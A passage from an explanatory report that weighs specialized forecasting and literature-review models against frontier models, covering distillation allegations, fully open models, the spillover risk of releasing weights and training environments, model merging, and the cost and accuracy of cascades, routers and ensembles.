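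- In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.
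- Days later Beijing made a similar charge against American companies, as the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) puts it.
- In September, the FBI and two other US agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, and dated the extraction to "at least late 2024". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that none of the four immediately responded to a request for comment.
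- At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Outsiders cannot verify the distillation allegations, because most of the evidence is in the American companies' own logs. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, in some cases to named researchers or senior staff. Its claim is specific, but Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has campaigned for export controls on chips, which it argues the findings support. The Chinese government's replies are not very consistent. The foreign ministry credited "high-level technological self-reliance", while the commerce ministry, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation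 as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. Some distillation quite likely took place, but it is much less clear how much of the resulting models' quality it explains.

The volume of frontier-model text used in training is a poor guide to its effect. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (an illustrative value), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, a tiny part of the many trillions in a modern training run. But DR Tulu's average benchmark score rose by 22 points after training on only 16,000 sessions, so a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can have a large effect.

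Nearly all the specialized forecasters started from Qwen or GLM, so the distillation accusations apply directly to them. A ministry that fine-tunes Qwen cannot find out whether Claude's text helped to train it, because Alibaba does not publish the training data. The alleged campaigns also brought the frontier companies some revenue, since the US agencies describe Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. These payments were presumably small next to the abilities gained, and the American companies clearly think they lost out. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid strengthening those companies therefore has little reason to reject Qwen over the alleged distillation, though it does matter to a buyer who wants a tool that could exist without them.

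By contrast, founder Zhang Yiming reportedly barred researchers at ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Outsiders would still have to take the company's word for this.

### Fully open models and human data

The two best-known families of fully open models are Olmo, developed by Ai2, and Apertus, developed by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the national supercomputing centre.

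Open models can still depend on other developers' models. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its published data show that it learned to reason partly from text written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, and that some of its instruction data came from OpenAI's models. Apertus, released two months earlier with 8 and 70 billion parameters, excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, but its instruction data also include other models' text. Openness lets a builder see these dependencies and, with enough money, remove the data in question and repeat the later stages of training. Some dependence would remain even then, because web pages written since late 2022 contain a good deal of text from ChatGPT.

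At its release, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3-32B, a model seven months older, on mathematics and reasoning tests. Apertus was roughly comparable to the Llama 3.1 generation of 2024 on general knowledge and weaker at mathematics and code. A stricter project, Comma, used only openly licensed and public-domain text. Its 7-billion-parameter models performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama, from 2023. As of late 2026, all of these models are well behind the best open-weight models, and Comma, which had the strictest data rules, is the furthest behind.

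Olmo may still be good enough for forecasting, because it nearly matched Qwen3-32B, and training greatly improved Qwen3-32B's forecasts in *Future-as-Label*. The training needs no teacher model if the questions come from prediction markets. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* provides code for training Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3 this way, using resolved yes-or-no market questions and a Brier reward. Training Olmo the same way would produce a forecaster whose whole training history an outsider could inspect. It would probably forecast less well than one built on GLM-5.3, but the size of the gap won't be known until someone tries it.

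Literature synthesis is much harder to make independent of frontier models, because people would have to write the training examples. Experts averaged 56 minutes per answer for OpenScholar's benchmark. At $60 an hour, 16,000 such answers would cost about $900,000, which is nearly 200 times the estimate for GPT-5's sessions and more than most ministries would pay. The answers would still not record the searches behind them. OpenScholar's approach of using a large open-weight model as the teacher is the practical compromise, since it needs no frontier API and the teacher's licence can allow it. The only remaining question is what the teacher itself learned from, which is disputed for most of the strong open-weight models now available.

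## What the release of a specialized reasoning model gives to agent builders

Specialized models benefit a good deal from general ones, and releasing them can also benefit general AI development. Suppose the health ministry pays for a forecasting model and its developers put everything online for other ministries to use. A company that builds autonomous agents can download the same files. If they improve its agents, that is capability spillover, an unintended gain to agent builders from work on a reasoning-support tool.

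### The parts of a release

| Part | What it contains | What an agent builder could take |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model | A starting point for more training, or changes to merge into another model |
| Training data | Questions, outcomes and example sessions | Practice material, or sessions to imitate |
| Training environment | Software in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward | A ready-made exercise to add to a general training run |
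| Recipe | Training code, settings and notes on what failed | Fewer wasted experiments |
| Tool library | Code that connects the model to search engines and other services | Working connections, which can also lead to other services |

The environment is the least familiar of these. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on a general model from Prime Intellect, describes an environment as containing a set of tasks, code that runs the model through a task until it finishes, and one or more formulas that score the result. In a forecasting environment, the tasks are past questions, a run consists of searches followed by a probability, and the formula can be the Brier score. Prime Intellect, which sells training and hosting, keeps environments separate from its training software, so a developer can add one without rewriting anything else.

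### Fixed pipelines and trained agents

Ordinary code controls when OpenScholar's language model writes, comments and revises. An agent builder who uses its weights gets a model that has been trained to write cited answers but has had hardly any training in deciding what to do next.

DR Tulu makes those decisions itself, with up to ten tool calls per question in the tests. Shao and colleagues found that it had learned to match its tools to the task. It used paper search for 90 per cent of its calls on questions about scientific literature, but web search and browsing for about 55 per cent of its calls on general topics. Ai2's fixed pipeline for scientific questions made one search call per query and tried to write a long report even when the question needed only a short factual answer.

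AlphaBet and the model in *Do Your Own Research* also learned from their rewards to choose their own research steps. The *Do Your Own Research* model has up to ten turns per question.

These newer models are therefore agents. The products built on them can still be reasoning-support tools, because the models only read and calculate, then produce a report or a probability for a person to use. But the scaffold imposes that limit, and anyone who has the weights can write another scaffold. DR Tulu's tool library lets users swap in new tools easily, so a builder could connect the model to email or a purchasing system. The model would probably use these tools badly at first, because it wasn't trained on them.

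Training also left out some abilities that autonomous agents need. One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next and did slightly worse than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because training rewarded each forecast separately, so it gave no credit for notes that helped later forecasts.

A fixed pipeline, or a forecaster such as OpenForecaster-8B that answers from supplied documents, suits someone who prefers specialized models because they are not agents. The scaffold then has to search well, because such a forecaster may do poorly when it searches for itself.

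### Does the training carry over to other agent tasks?

Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasting training improves coding, computer use or general agent benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues went furthest beyond forecasting, testing general knowledge and reasoning, and found better calibration there. They hope, but have not shown, that larger training runs will also make models better at seeking information and updating their beliefs. That hope is reasonable for forecasting, though a critic of open release would worry about those same improvements.

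There is more evidence about search. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only questions that need long answers, yet it also raised the average score on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 62.4. The score on one of them, which requires navigating websites to find information, rose from 31.9 to 39.1. All three are still search tasks, so the result is little evidence about agents that do other work.

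In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on search questions alone, then tested them in four environments they had not trained in. The last column shows the larger model's score when it trained in the test environment instead.

| Test environment | 3B model, before and after | 7B model, before and after | 7B model trained there |
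|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a simulated website | 15.3 → 23.0 | 28.6 → 47.1 | 86.5 |
| Crafting items in a text game | 14.5 → 22.8 | 33.6 → 35.3 | 80.9 |
| Household tasks | 13.2 → 12.1 | 26.6 → 16.8 | 92.0 |
| Moving through a grid world | 61.8 → 65.7 | 67.0 → 80.3 | 88.8 |

On average, search training added 4.7 points to the 3B model and 5.9 to the 7B model, although the 7B model dropped nearly ten points on household tasks. Training the 7B model in one of the other environments changed its scores elsewhere by between −3.2 and +6.7 points on average, so the gain from search was not unusual. A builder who wants a shopping agent gains about three times as much by training it to shop as by training it to search. However, Xi and colleagues found that models trained in several environments in turn forgot little of what they had learned before, so search training may be more useful as part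 of a general training run than it appears from this table.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, are more pessimistic. In their early experiments, training raised scores in the training environment but lowered them in unseen ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately in each of four environments. Skills carried over better from environments that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Realism mattered less, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than realistic household tasks did.

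By these two criteria, a forecasting environment probably falls in the middle. News articles contain many details to sort through, but a forecast takes only a few searches. The forecasting environment seems most similar to the simulated shopping website, which Liu and colleagues rated medium for how well skills carried over. This comparison is only a guess, and the pattern they found comes from only four environments.

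The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on identical mathematics problems changed their performance in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. Imitation training made a Gemma 3 model worse at everything outside the training subject. DR Tulu's training began with imitation, so its weights could be a worse starting point for a coding agent than the original Qwen3-8B.

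*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. The median number of steps it took fell from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. The behaviours that changed were those the training tasks and reward favoured. If that holds generally, training a model on forecasting will mostly teach it to weigh evidence and state a sensible probability, and will not teach it to find a bug or recover from a failed command, because the reward never depends on either.

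*AutoEnv* (2025) described learning across environments as "largely unmeasured", and that is still true for forecasting. The AlphaBet and OpenForecaster models are public, so anyone with a few servers could test GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-8B on a coding benchmark and a computer-use benchmark, before and after forecasting training. Testing both would help show whether the result depends on the starting model.

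### Merging a specialist into a general model

An agent builder may be able to use a specialist's weights without any further training. Merging starts from the difference between the specialist and its base model:

τ = θ(specialist) − θ(base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Adding τ to the base recovers the specialist. Adding a combination of several specialists' differences to the base gives one model that may have all their skills.

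Averaging is the obvious way to combine specialist models, and it weakens each one. If training raised a weight by 0.03 in a coding specialist and left it unchanged in two others, the average change is 0.01, a third of the coding specialist's change. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because the changes can be sparse and often affect different weights in each agent. Training had changed only 3.2 per cent of the weights in the team's coding agent, but about half of those in its agents for tool use and long documents. The team therefore averaged changes only for weights that had changed in several specialists, and kept the other changes at full strength or slightly increased them.

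The merged model had the highest average score across 12 tasks of all the models compared. It scored highest on nine of the tasks, beating even the specialists it was merged from. Yuan and colleagues also point to UI-TARS2, an industrial computer-use agent whose developers trained specialists separately and then merged them, so specialists are already being used to build general agents.

The main test did not include a forecaster, and nobody seems to have merged one into a general agent. The method needs specialists that share a base model, and OpenForecaster-8B and DR Tulu-8B both started from Qwen3-8B. A hobbyist could try to combine them with a coding agent from the same base. DR Tulu might merge less well because its training included imitation, which tends to change weights more widely than reinforcement learning does. *ARM* (2026), which proposes another way to combine agents without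 training, notes that most merging methods were developed on tasks with a single question and answer, so they may work less well for long tasks.

Merging mostly helps people who build small open agents. A frontier company's model does not start from Qwen3-8B, so the company cannot simply add a public specialist's weight changes to it. The company would get more from the environment, which it can use to train any model.

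### Reuse of a public environment

*Do Your Own Research* lists its environment, its questions and a record of each run as released, but not the trained weights. The environment is on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, a public registry of training exercises. The release gives agent builders the part that transfers most easily to another model.

Developers could add it to a general training run with little work. Prime Intellect's software combines several environments into one and uses a label on each task to send it to the right scoring code. INTELLECT-3, a general model, was trained this way on 2,200 search questions from DeepDive, a public dataset by Z.ai, alongside mathematics, code, science, logic and software engineering. Search made up about 3 per cent of the roughly 73,000 problems, excluding software engineering. The model was trained on all the subjects together, so it is hard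 to say what the search questions contributed.

No general agent seems to have been trained on a public forecasting environment yet, but this is weak evidence because *Do Your Own Research* appeared only in October 2026. Known reuse has been closer to the original purpose. AlphaBet trains in the environment that Ye and colleagues built for Forecast-Dojo, and the two papers share a lead author. DR Tulu's use of questions from the OpenScholar demo shows that data from a fixed pipeline can help train an agent, though DR Tulu reviews literature, as OpenScholar does.

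People who think such releases matter little can point out that nearly everything behind this one was already public. Anyone could download the Qwen weights, the training algorithm and Prime Intellect's software, and Polymarket publishes its questions and outcomes. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises more than 2,500 community environments on the hub. They can argue that one more environment adds little, and that a frontier company could build its own version from the same market data.

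The opposing case starts from the scarcity of environments. Liu and colleagues write that environments are costly to build and that most public ones cover a narrow set of websites or workflows. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025), published when the hub opened that August, made a similar complaint and argued that each new environment makes open models more competitive. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Its later *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) also weakens the argument from scarcity, reporting that bounties and a residency brought in more than 400 environments and tests within two months. Environments were scarcer in 2025 than they are now, although a count doesn't measure their quality.

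A better version of this argument is that forecasting teaches a model to give accurate probabilities, while the mathematics, science and search tasks in INTELLECT-3 all have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. An agent that can estimate its own chance of success should choose better plans and judge better when to stop and ask a person, which many people worried about AI risk would welcome.

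In the published environment, however, most of the distinctive parts are useful only for forecasting:

- A three-layer filter removes pages that reveal later events. A coding agent does not have this problem.
- About three quarters of the 2,113 training questions concern politics, cryptocurrency or finance. They become unsafe to use once newer base models have learned the outcomes.
- The explicit record of beliefs, which might help other agents, comes from BLF, a scaffold that was already public.
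- Training did teach the model to submit a forecast almost every time, and with fewer searches (2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8). Any agent needs to finish within its limits, but many other environments can teach that too.

On this evidence, the release is probably of very little use to agent builders, though quite useful to other forecasting teams. This judgement could change if someone found that learning to state accurate probabilities makes agents better planners.

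The choice of platform may have mattered more to agent builders than the released files. Prime Intellect says the hub exists to help build "open AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and it gave the forecasting team free credits for training. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) presents its training service as a platform for "self-improving agents", and a successful forecaster advertises that service. A team that chose a specialized model to avoid supporting general agents should consider this when deciding where to train and publish.

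### What each form of release withholds

| Release | What agent builders do not get | Cost to science and to users |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Any of the files | Outsiders cannot inspect the model, repeat the training or run it on confidential material |
| Weights without the recipe | The data, environment and training code | Nobody can check the training questions for leaks or repeat the training on a newer base |
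| Recipe without the weights | The finished model | Others have to pay for training before they can use the model or check the result |
| Delayed release | Early use | Checks come late, and the model may be out of date |
| Restrictive licence | Legal permission for certain uses | Careful users avoid even doubtful cases, while breaches are hard to detect |

Hosted access offers the most protection, though a competitor could still collect the model's answers and train on them. It also undermines much of the reason for having a specialized model, because the ministry would again depend on a vendor and could not send the vendor classified reports.

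Developers often release a model's weights without its training data or training code. Of the seven trained research models that Shao and colleagues compare, WebThinker, WebExplorer and Tongyi Deep Research came with only weights and evaluation code. Search-R1, ASearcher and DR Tulu also came with training data and training code, while SFR-DeepResearch came with none of these. The weights are enough for a ministry that only wants to run a model, but an agent builder gains little from them beyond the chance to merge them with another model's. Missing training data would have mattered for Mantic's forecaster, because its training questions overlapped in time with its test questions. A builder that withholds its training questions could still let a few outside reviewers check them.

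*Do Your Own Research* did roughly the reverse, releasing the environment, which an agent builder could use, but not the model, which a ministry could use. This would be an odd choice for limiting spillover, but it is a better one for other researchers, who can train their own forecaster and see whether they get the same result.

A specialized model loses much of its value if its release is delayed, because newer general models soon overtake it. If a forecaster leads those models for only about two months, as in the earlier estimate based on AlphaBet, and its developers wait six months to release it, it will already be behind when it comes out.

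A licence could allow every use except training general agents. A large company with lawyers would probably obey it, but an anonymous developer might not, and nobody could easily tell that a finished agent had been trained on 2,000 forecasting questions. The licence would also be hard to word, because DR Tulu and AlphaBet are agents themselves, and a ban on training agents would stop other researchers from improving them.

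For most forecasting models and literature tools, the benefits of full release seem to outweigh the likely spillover. The balance is uncertain for models trained over many turns on large collections of tasks, especially with tools that do more than read and calculate. Developers of these models could run a few coding and computer-use benchmarks before and after training, and publish the results with the weights. If the scores rise by more than chance, they can still withhold the training environment.

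## Designs that mix specialized and frontier models

A builder can combine a specialized model with a frontier model in one tool. In a cascade, the specialized model answers every question first, and the tool passes only the questions with doubtful answers to the frontier model. An ensemble runs both models on every question and averages their answers. A builder can also keep the base model separate from the rest of the tool, so that they can swap in another model later.

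### What a cascade costs

Suppose the ministry's forecasting tool is a cascade. It works in three steps.

1. The specialized model reads the retrieved articles and gives a forecast, with some measure of its confidence.
2. The scaffold compares that confidence with a threshold, which the builder has chosen using past questions.
3. If the confidence is high enough, the analyst gets the small model's forecast. Otherwise the scaffold sends the question and the articles to the frontier model, and she gets that forecast instead.

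The average cost of a query is

C = s + e × a

Here s is the small model's cost, a is the frontier model's cost, and e is the share of queries that the tool escalates. At the forecasting prices given earlier, $0.011 and $0.24, escalating 15 per cent of queries gives

0.011 + 0.15 × 0.24 = $0.047

That is about a fifth of the price of using the frontier model for everything. For a million forecasts a year, payments to the frontier company would fall from $240,000 to $36,000, but that $36,000 would still be 77 per cent of total spending on models. Frontier spending would also fall to more than 15 per cent of its original level if the hard questions need longer answers, and to 30 per cent if they cost twice the average.

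Data from Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to many models, show a similar split. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14 per cent of estimated spending. On those figures, closed models cost about eight times as much per token.

### How well routers recognize hard questions

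A router chooses a model from the question alone, before any model has tried to answer. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) cites early claims that FrugalGPT, a cascade, saved up to 98.3 per cent and Microsoft's router up to 60 per cent. More recent comparisons are much less favourable to routers and cascades.

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, from coding to office work. For comparison, they chose at random between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's. No router beat the random choice, and the worst scored 10.5 points lower. The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was. In five settings, the routers tended to send questions that need long answers to cheaper models, although such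 questions, like a request to summarize vaccine trials, are usually harder.

Part of the problem is how developers score routers. Wang and colleagues use a standard model of test results, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Escalating the question from a model of ability θ₂ to one of ability θ₁ then raises the chance of a right answer by

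σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

Suppose the larger model has an ability of 2 and the small model has an ability of 0. On a question of difficulty 1, they succeed 73 and 27 per cent of the time respectively, so escalation adds 46 points. On a question of difficulty 5, they succeed about 5 and 1 per cent of the time, so escalation adds only 4 points. A router built to get the most accuracy per dollar will therefore leave the hardest questions with the small model. In the team's data, escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave 6.3 points more accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth.

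Wang and colleagues think most users would want the stronger model to try the hardest questions anyway, though they present this as a judgement. In a decision tool, a question that both models will probably get wrong should go to a person. Benchmarks don't give credit for doing this either. *RouterArena* (2025), for example, averages accuracy over all its questions, so a question about a possible pandemic would count no more than a trivial one.

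Better router engineering has not helped much so far. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that they reached similar accuracy, far below that of a perfect router, and failed on the same questions. Training on 300,000 queries, with larger models, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Wang and colleagues trained their own difficulty predictor and found that ten times as much data did not improve it on unfamiliar kinds of question. They suspect that a question contains little information about how hard it is.

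Their results also suggest a simpler way to save money, which is to use Gemini 3.7 Flash for everything. This would cost 4 per cent as much as using Opus 5, compared with 15 per cent or more for the cascade above. Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus overall. The gap was larger on hard questions, at 7.2 points, but the margin of error was 7.6. This option reduces spending on frontier companies but doesn't end dependence on them.

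### Confident mistakes

A cascade has more information than a router because the small model has already tried to answer. But this helps only if the small model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this with three small closed models in educational assessment. The cascade that started with Claude Haiku matched the large model's accuracy for little more than the cost of Haiku alone. GPT Nano was underconfident, so its cascade escalated 47 per cent of decisions. Gemini Lite's confidence was about the same for every decision, so its cascade saved money but never matched the large model's accuracy.

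*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how much accuracy a cascade loses at different thresholds. In the cascade, a small model called JEV picks the better of two answers and passes doubtful cases to OpenAI's GPT-6. The table covers the hard pairs, in which the worse answer is written more elaborately. The last column assumes every case costs the same.

| Confidence needed to keep JEV's verdict | Cases escalated | GPT-6's accuracy retained | Frontier spending avoided |
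|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 52% | 98.9% | about 48% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 99.6% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 100% | 24% |

When both answers had a similar style, the 0.90 threshold did not reduce accuracy. The elaborate writing in the hard pairs seems to have caused more errors without lowering JEV's confidence scores. Of its verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, 17 per cent were wrong on the hard pairs and 5 per cent on the pairs with similar styles. On prose with no reference answer, its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so no threshold would have helped. A literature tool often has to judge this sort of material, such as a polished paper that overstates a small trial.

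Escalation would not catch every confident mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), mistakes shared by the cheap and larger models were most common among the cheap model's most confident verdicts, where they made up 80 to 93 per cent of its errors. These shared mistakes do not make the cascade worse than the larger model alone, but they make agreement between the two models weak evidence that their shared verdict is right.

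Forecasting adds another difficulty, because a probability near 0 or 100 per cent looks confident even when it is wrong. Suppose the cascade escalates only forecasts between 30 and 70 per cent. If the small model has missed the reports of infected farm workers and gives the bird flu strain a 2 per cent chance of spreading between people, the question never reaches the frontier model. A better rule would also escalate when repeated attempts disagree or the search has found few relevant articles. The builder should also send the frontier model a random sample of the questions it would otherwise not receive, to measure how often the small model makes errors that the rule misses. Checking one in twenty would add about a cent to the average cost of a forecast.

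The analyst knows which questions matter most, so she should be able to escalate them herself. Some research tools already let users ask for more work on a question. Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* says that Asta's paper search runs in a fast mode unless the user asks for an extensive set of papers. Edison Scientific's *Agents* lists a standard literature agent at one credit per use and a more thorough version at five. For a ministry with a few dozen important questions a year, letting the analyst choose may work better than any automatic threshold and would cost very little.

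### Averaging two forecasts

In the simplest ensemble, both models forecast every question independently and the scaffold averages the two probabilities. If the forecasts are p₁ and p₂ and the outcome is y, the average's squared error is

½(p₁ − y)² + ½(p₂ − y)² − ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

The first two terms are the average of the models' separate errors. The last term reduces the ensemble's error when the models disagree, so the ensemble always does at least as well as the average of its members. It beats the frontier model alone if the specialized model's Brier score is worse by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the specialized model's score must be worse by less than 0.02.

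In *Do Your Own Research*, the trained Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.255, where lower is better. If their forecasts differed by, for example, 20 points, the average of the two forecasts would score about 0.245, better than either model alone.

An ensemble can therefore give better forecasts than a cascade, but it does little to reduce frontier spending. One forecast from each model costs $0.251, of which $0.24 goes to the frontier company. An ensemble saves money only when the specialized model's forecasts replace some of several frontier forecasts, as in Mantic's best combination, where two of the five forecasts came from its own model.

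Literature summaries cannot be averaged in this way. The tool could pool the papers that both models found and show the analyst where the models' conclusions differ, but it would miss any error that both models share.

### Replacing the base model

To make the base model replaceable, a builder keeps everything that depends on a particular model, such as its prompts and output format, in one small part of the code, separate from the document library, the search code and a set of test questions. When a new model comes out, the builder runs the test questions on it, adjusts the prompts, and switches if the results are good enough. The builder keeps the old model available in case something goes wrong.

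According to Edison Scientific's documentation, PaperQA2 uses OpenAI models by default but supports every model available through LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers' models a common interface.

A new model can work in an existing tool without improving it, so it is worth testing before switching. Bragg and colleagues tested Ai2's Scholar QA pipeline with several models on ScholarQA-CS2. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pipeline scored 87.7 and cost about $0.13 per question. With the newer GPT-5, it scored slightly lower, at 85.9, and cost more than eight times as much, at $1.10. With GPT-4o mini, it cost about a cent but scored 78.5.

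Fine-tuned models are harder to swap in because their training ties them to a particular format. Ai2 warns that AstaBrief may behave inconsistently with prompts that differ from the one used in training. A builder who swaps in such a model may therefore need to change some of the surrounding code.

The main benefit of a replaceable base is that a ministry can start with a frontier API and move to an open-weight model once one passes its tests, without losing the work it has put into the rest of the tool. This design doesn't reduce spending on frontier models until the ministry switches.

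### What tool builders do

Elicit has mixed models from the beginning. In 2021 it combined GPT-3 with smaller BERT-type language models, according to Tay. Elicit says on its support page that its current models are customized so that summaries reflect what a paper reports rather than what is usually true, but it doesn't say whether that means fine-tuning or careful prompting.

Ai2 has gone further towards using its own models. *Asta* lists AstaBrief as available in Ai2's research assistant, and Wiggers calls it Asta's fast report-generation model. Each fast report therefore avoids a frontier API charge. AstaBrief's training still relied on frontier models, since Claude and OpenAI models wrote many of the reports in its training data and GPT-4.1 was one of the two judges that compared them. Asta also produces reports with the multi-step pipeline described in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), which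 has run on closed models too.

Ai2's small research agent DR Tulu 2 could be the first stage of a more independent cascade. Ai2 trained it without distillation, and it beat an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model by more than 8 points on average across ten benchmarks. As few as 100 training questions improved an agent on a new research task, so a ministry could plausibly adapt DR Tulu 2 to its own archive. However, a cascade also needs a reliable way to detect the first stage's wrong answers, and those benchmarks measure only accuracy.

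Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the research organisation FutureHouse, uses specialized and general models for different steps in its PaperQA3 system. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron Parse extracts text, figures and tables from hundreds of thousands of pages a day. A general language model then decides what to examine and when to answer. PaperQA3 was 15 to 45 per cent more accurate than PaperQA2, mostly on Edison's own tests, though several other changes between the versions may have contributed. Edison also gave the general model more freedom, because newer models no longer needed PaperQA2's tightly controlled steps. Specialized models may therefore continue to do the reading and sorting while general models take over more of the reasoning.

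Other builders rely mainly on frontier companies' models but keep the option to switch models. According to MAXQDA's *What AI models are used?*, its research software mainly uses Claude and Gemini, but the models may change. In November 2025 Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, described a system that splits each request into smaller tasks and picks a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for each task.

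Harvey has since built its own model on Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that model costs had pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June. The margin turned positive after the switch to its own model. This is strong evidence that a large user can save money by leaving frontier APIs, but it does not show whether the legal work stayed as good.

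Most companies have not gone that far. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reports that the software firm SmartBear is testing whether to send some of its prompts to open-weight models. Its reasons are lower cost, faster answers and the risk that a frontier laboratory will launch a competing product. A senior engineer at the consultancy PwC said that clients often ask about such a move but that he had not yet seen it at scale. None of these companies mentions AI risk as a reason, so a large enough cut in frontier prices could bring them back to frontier models.
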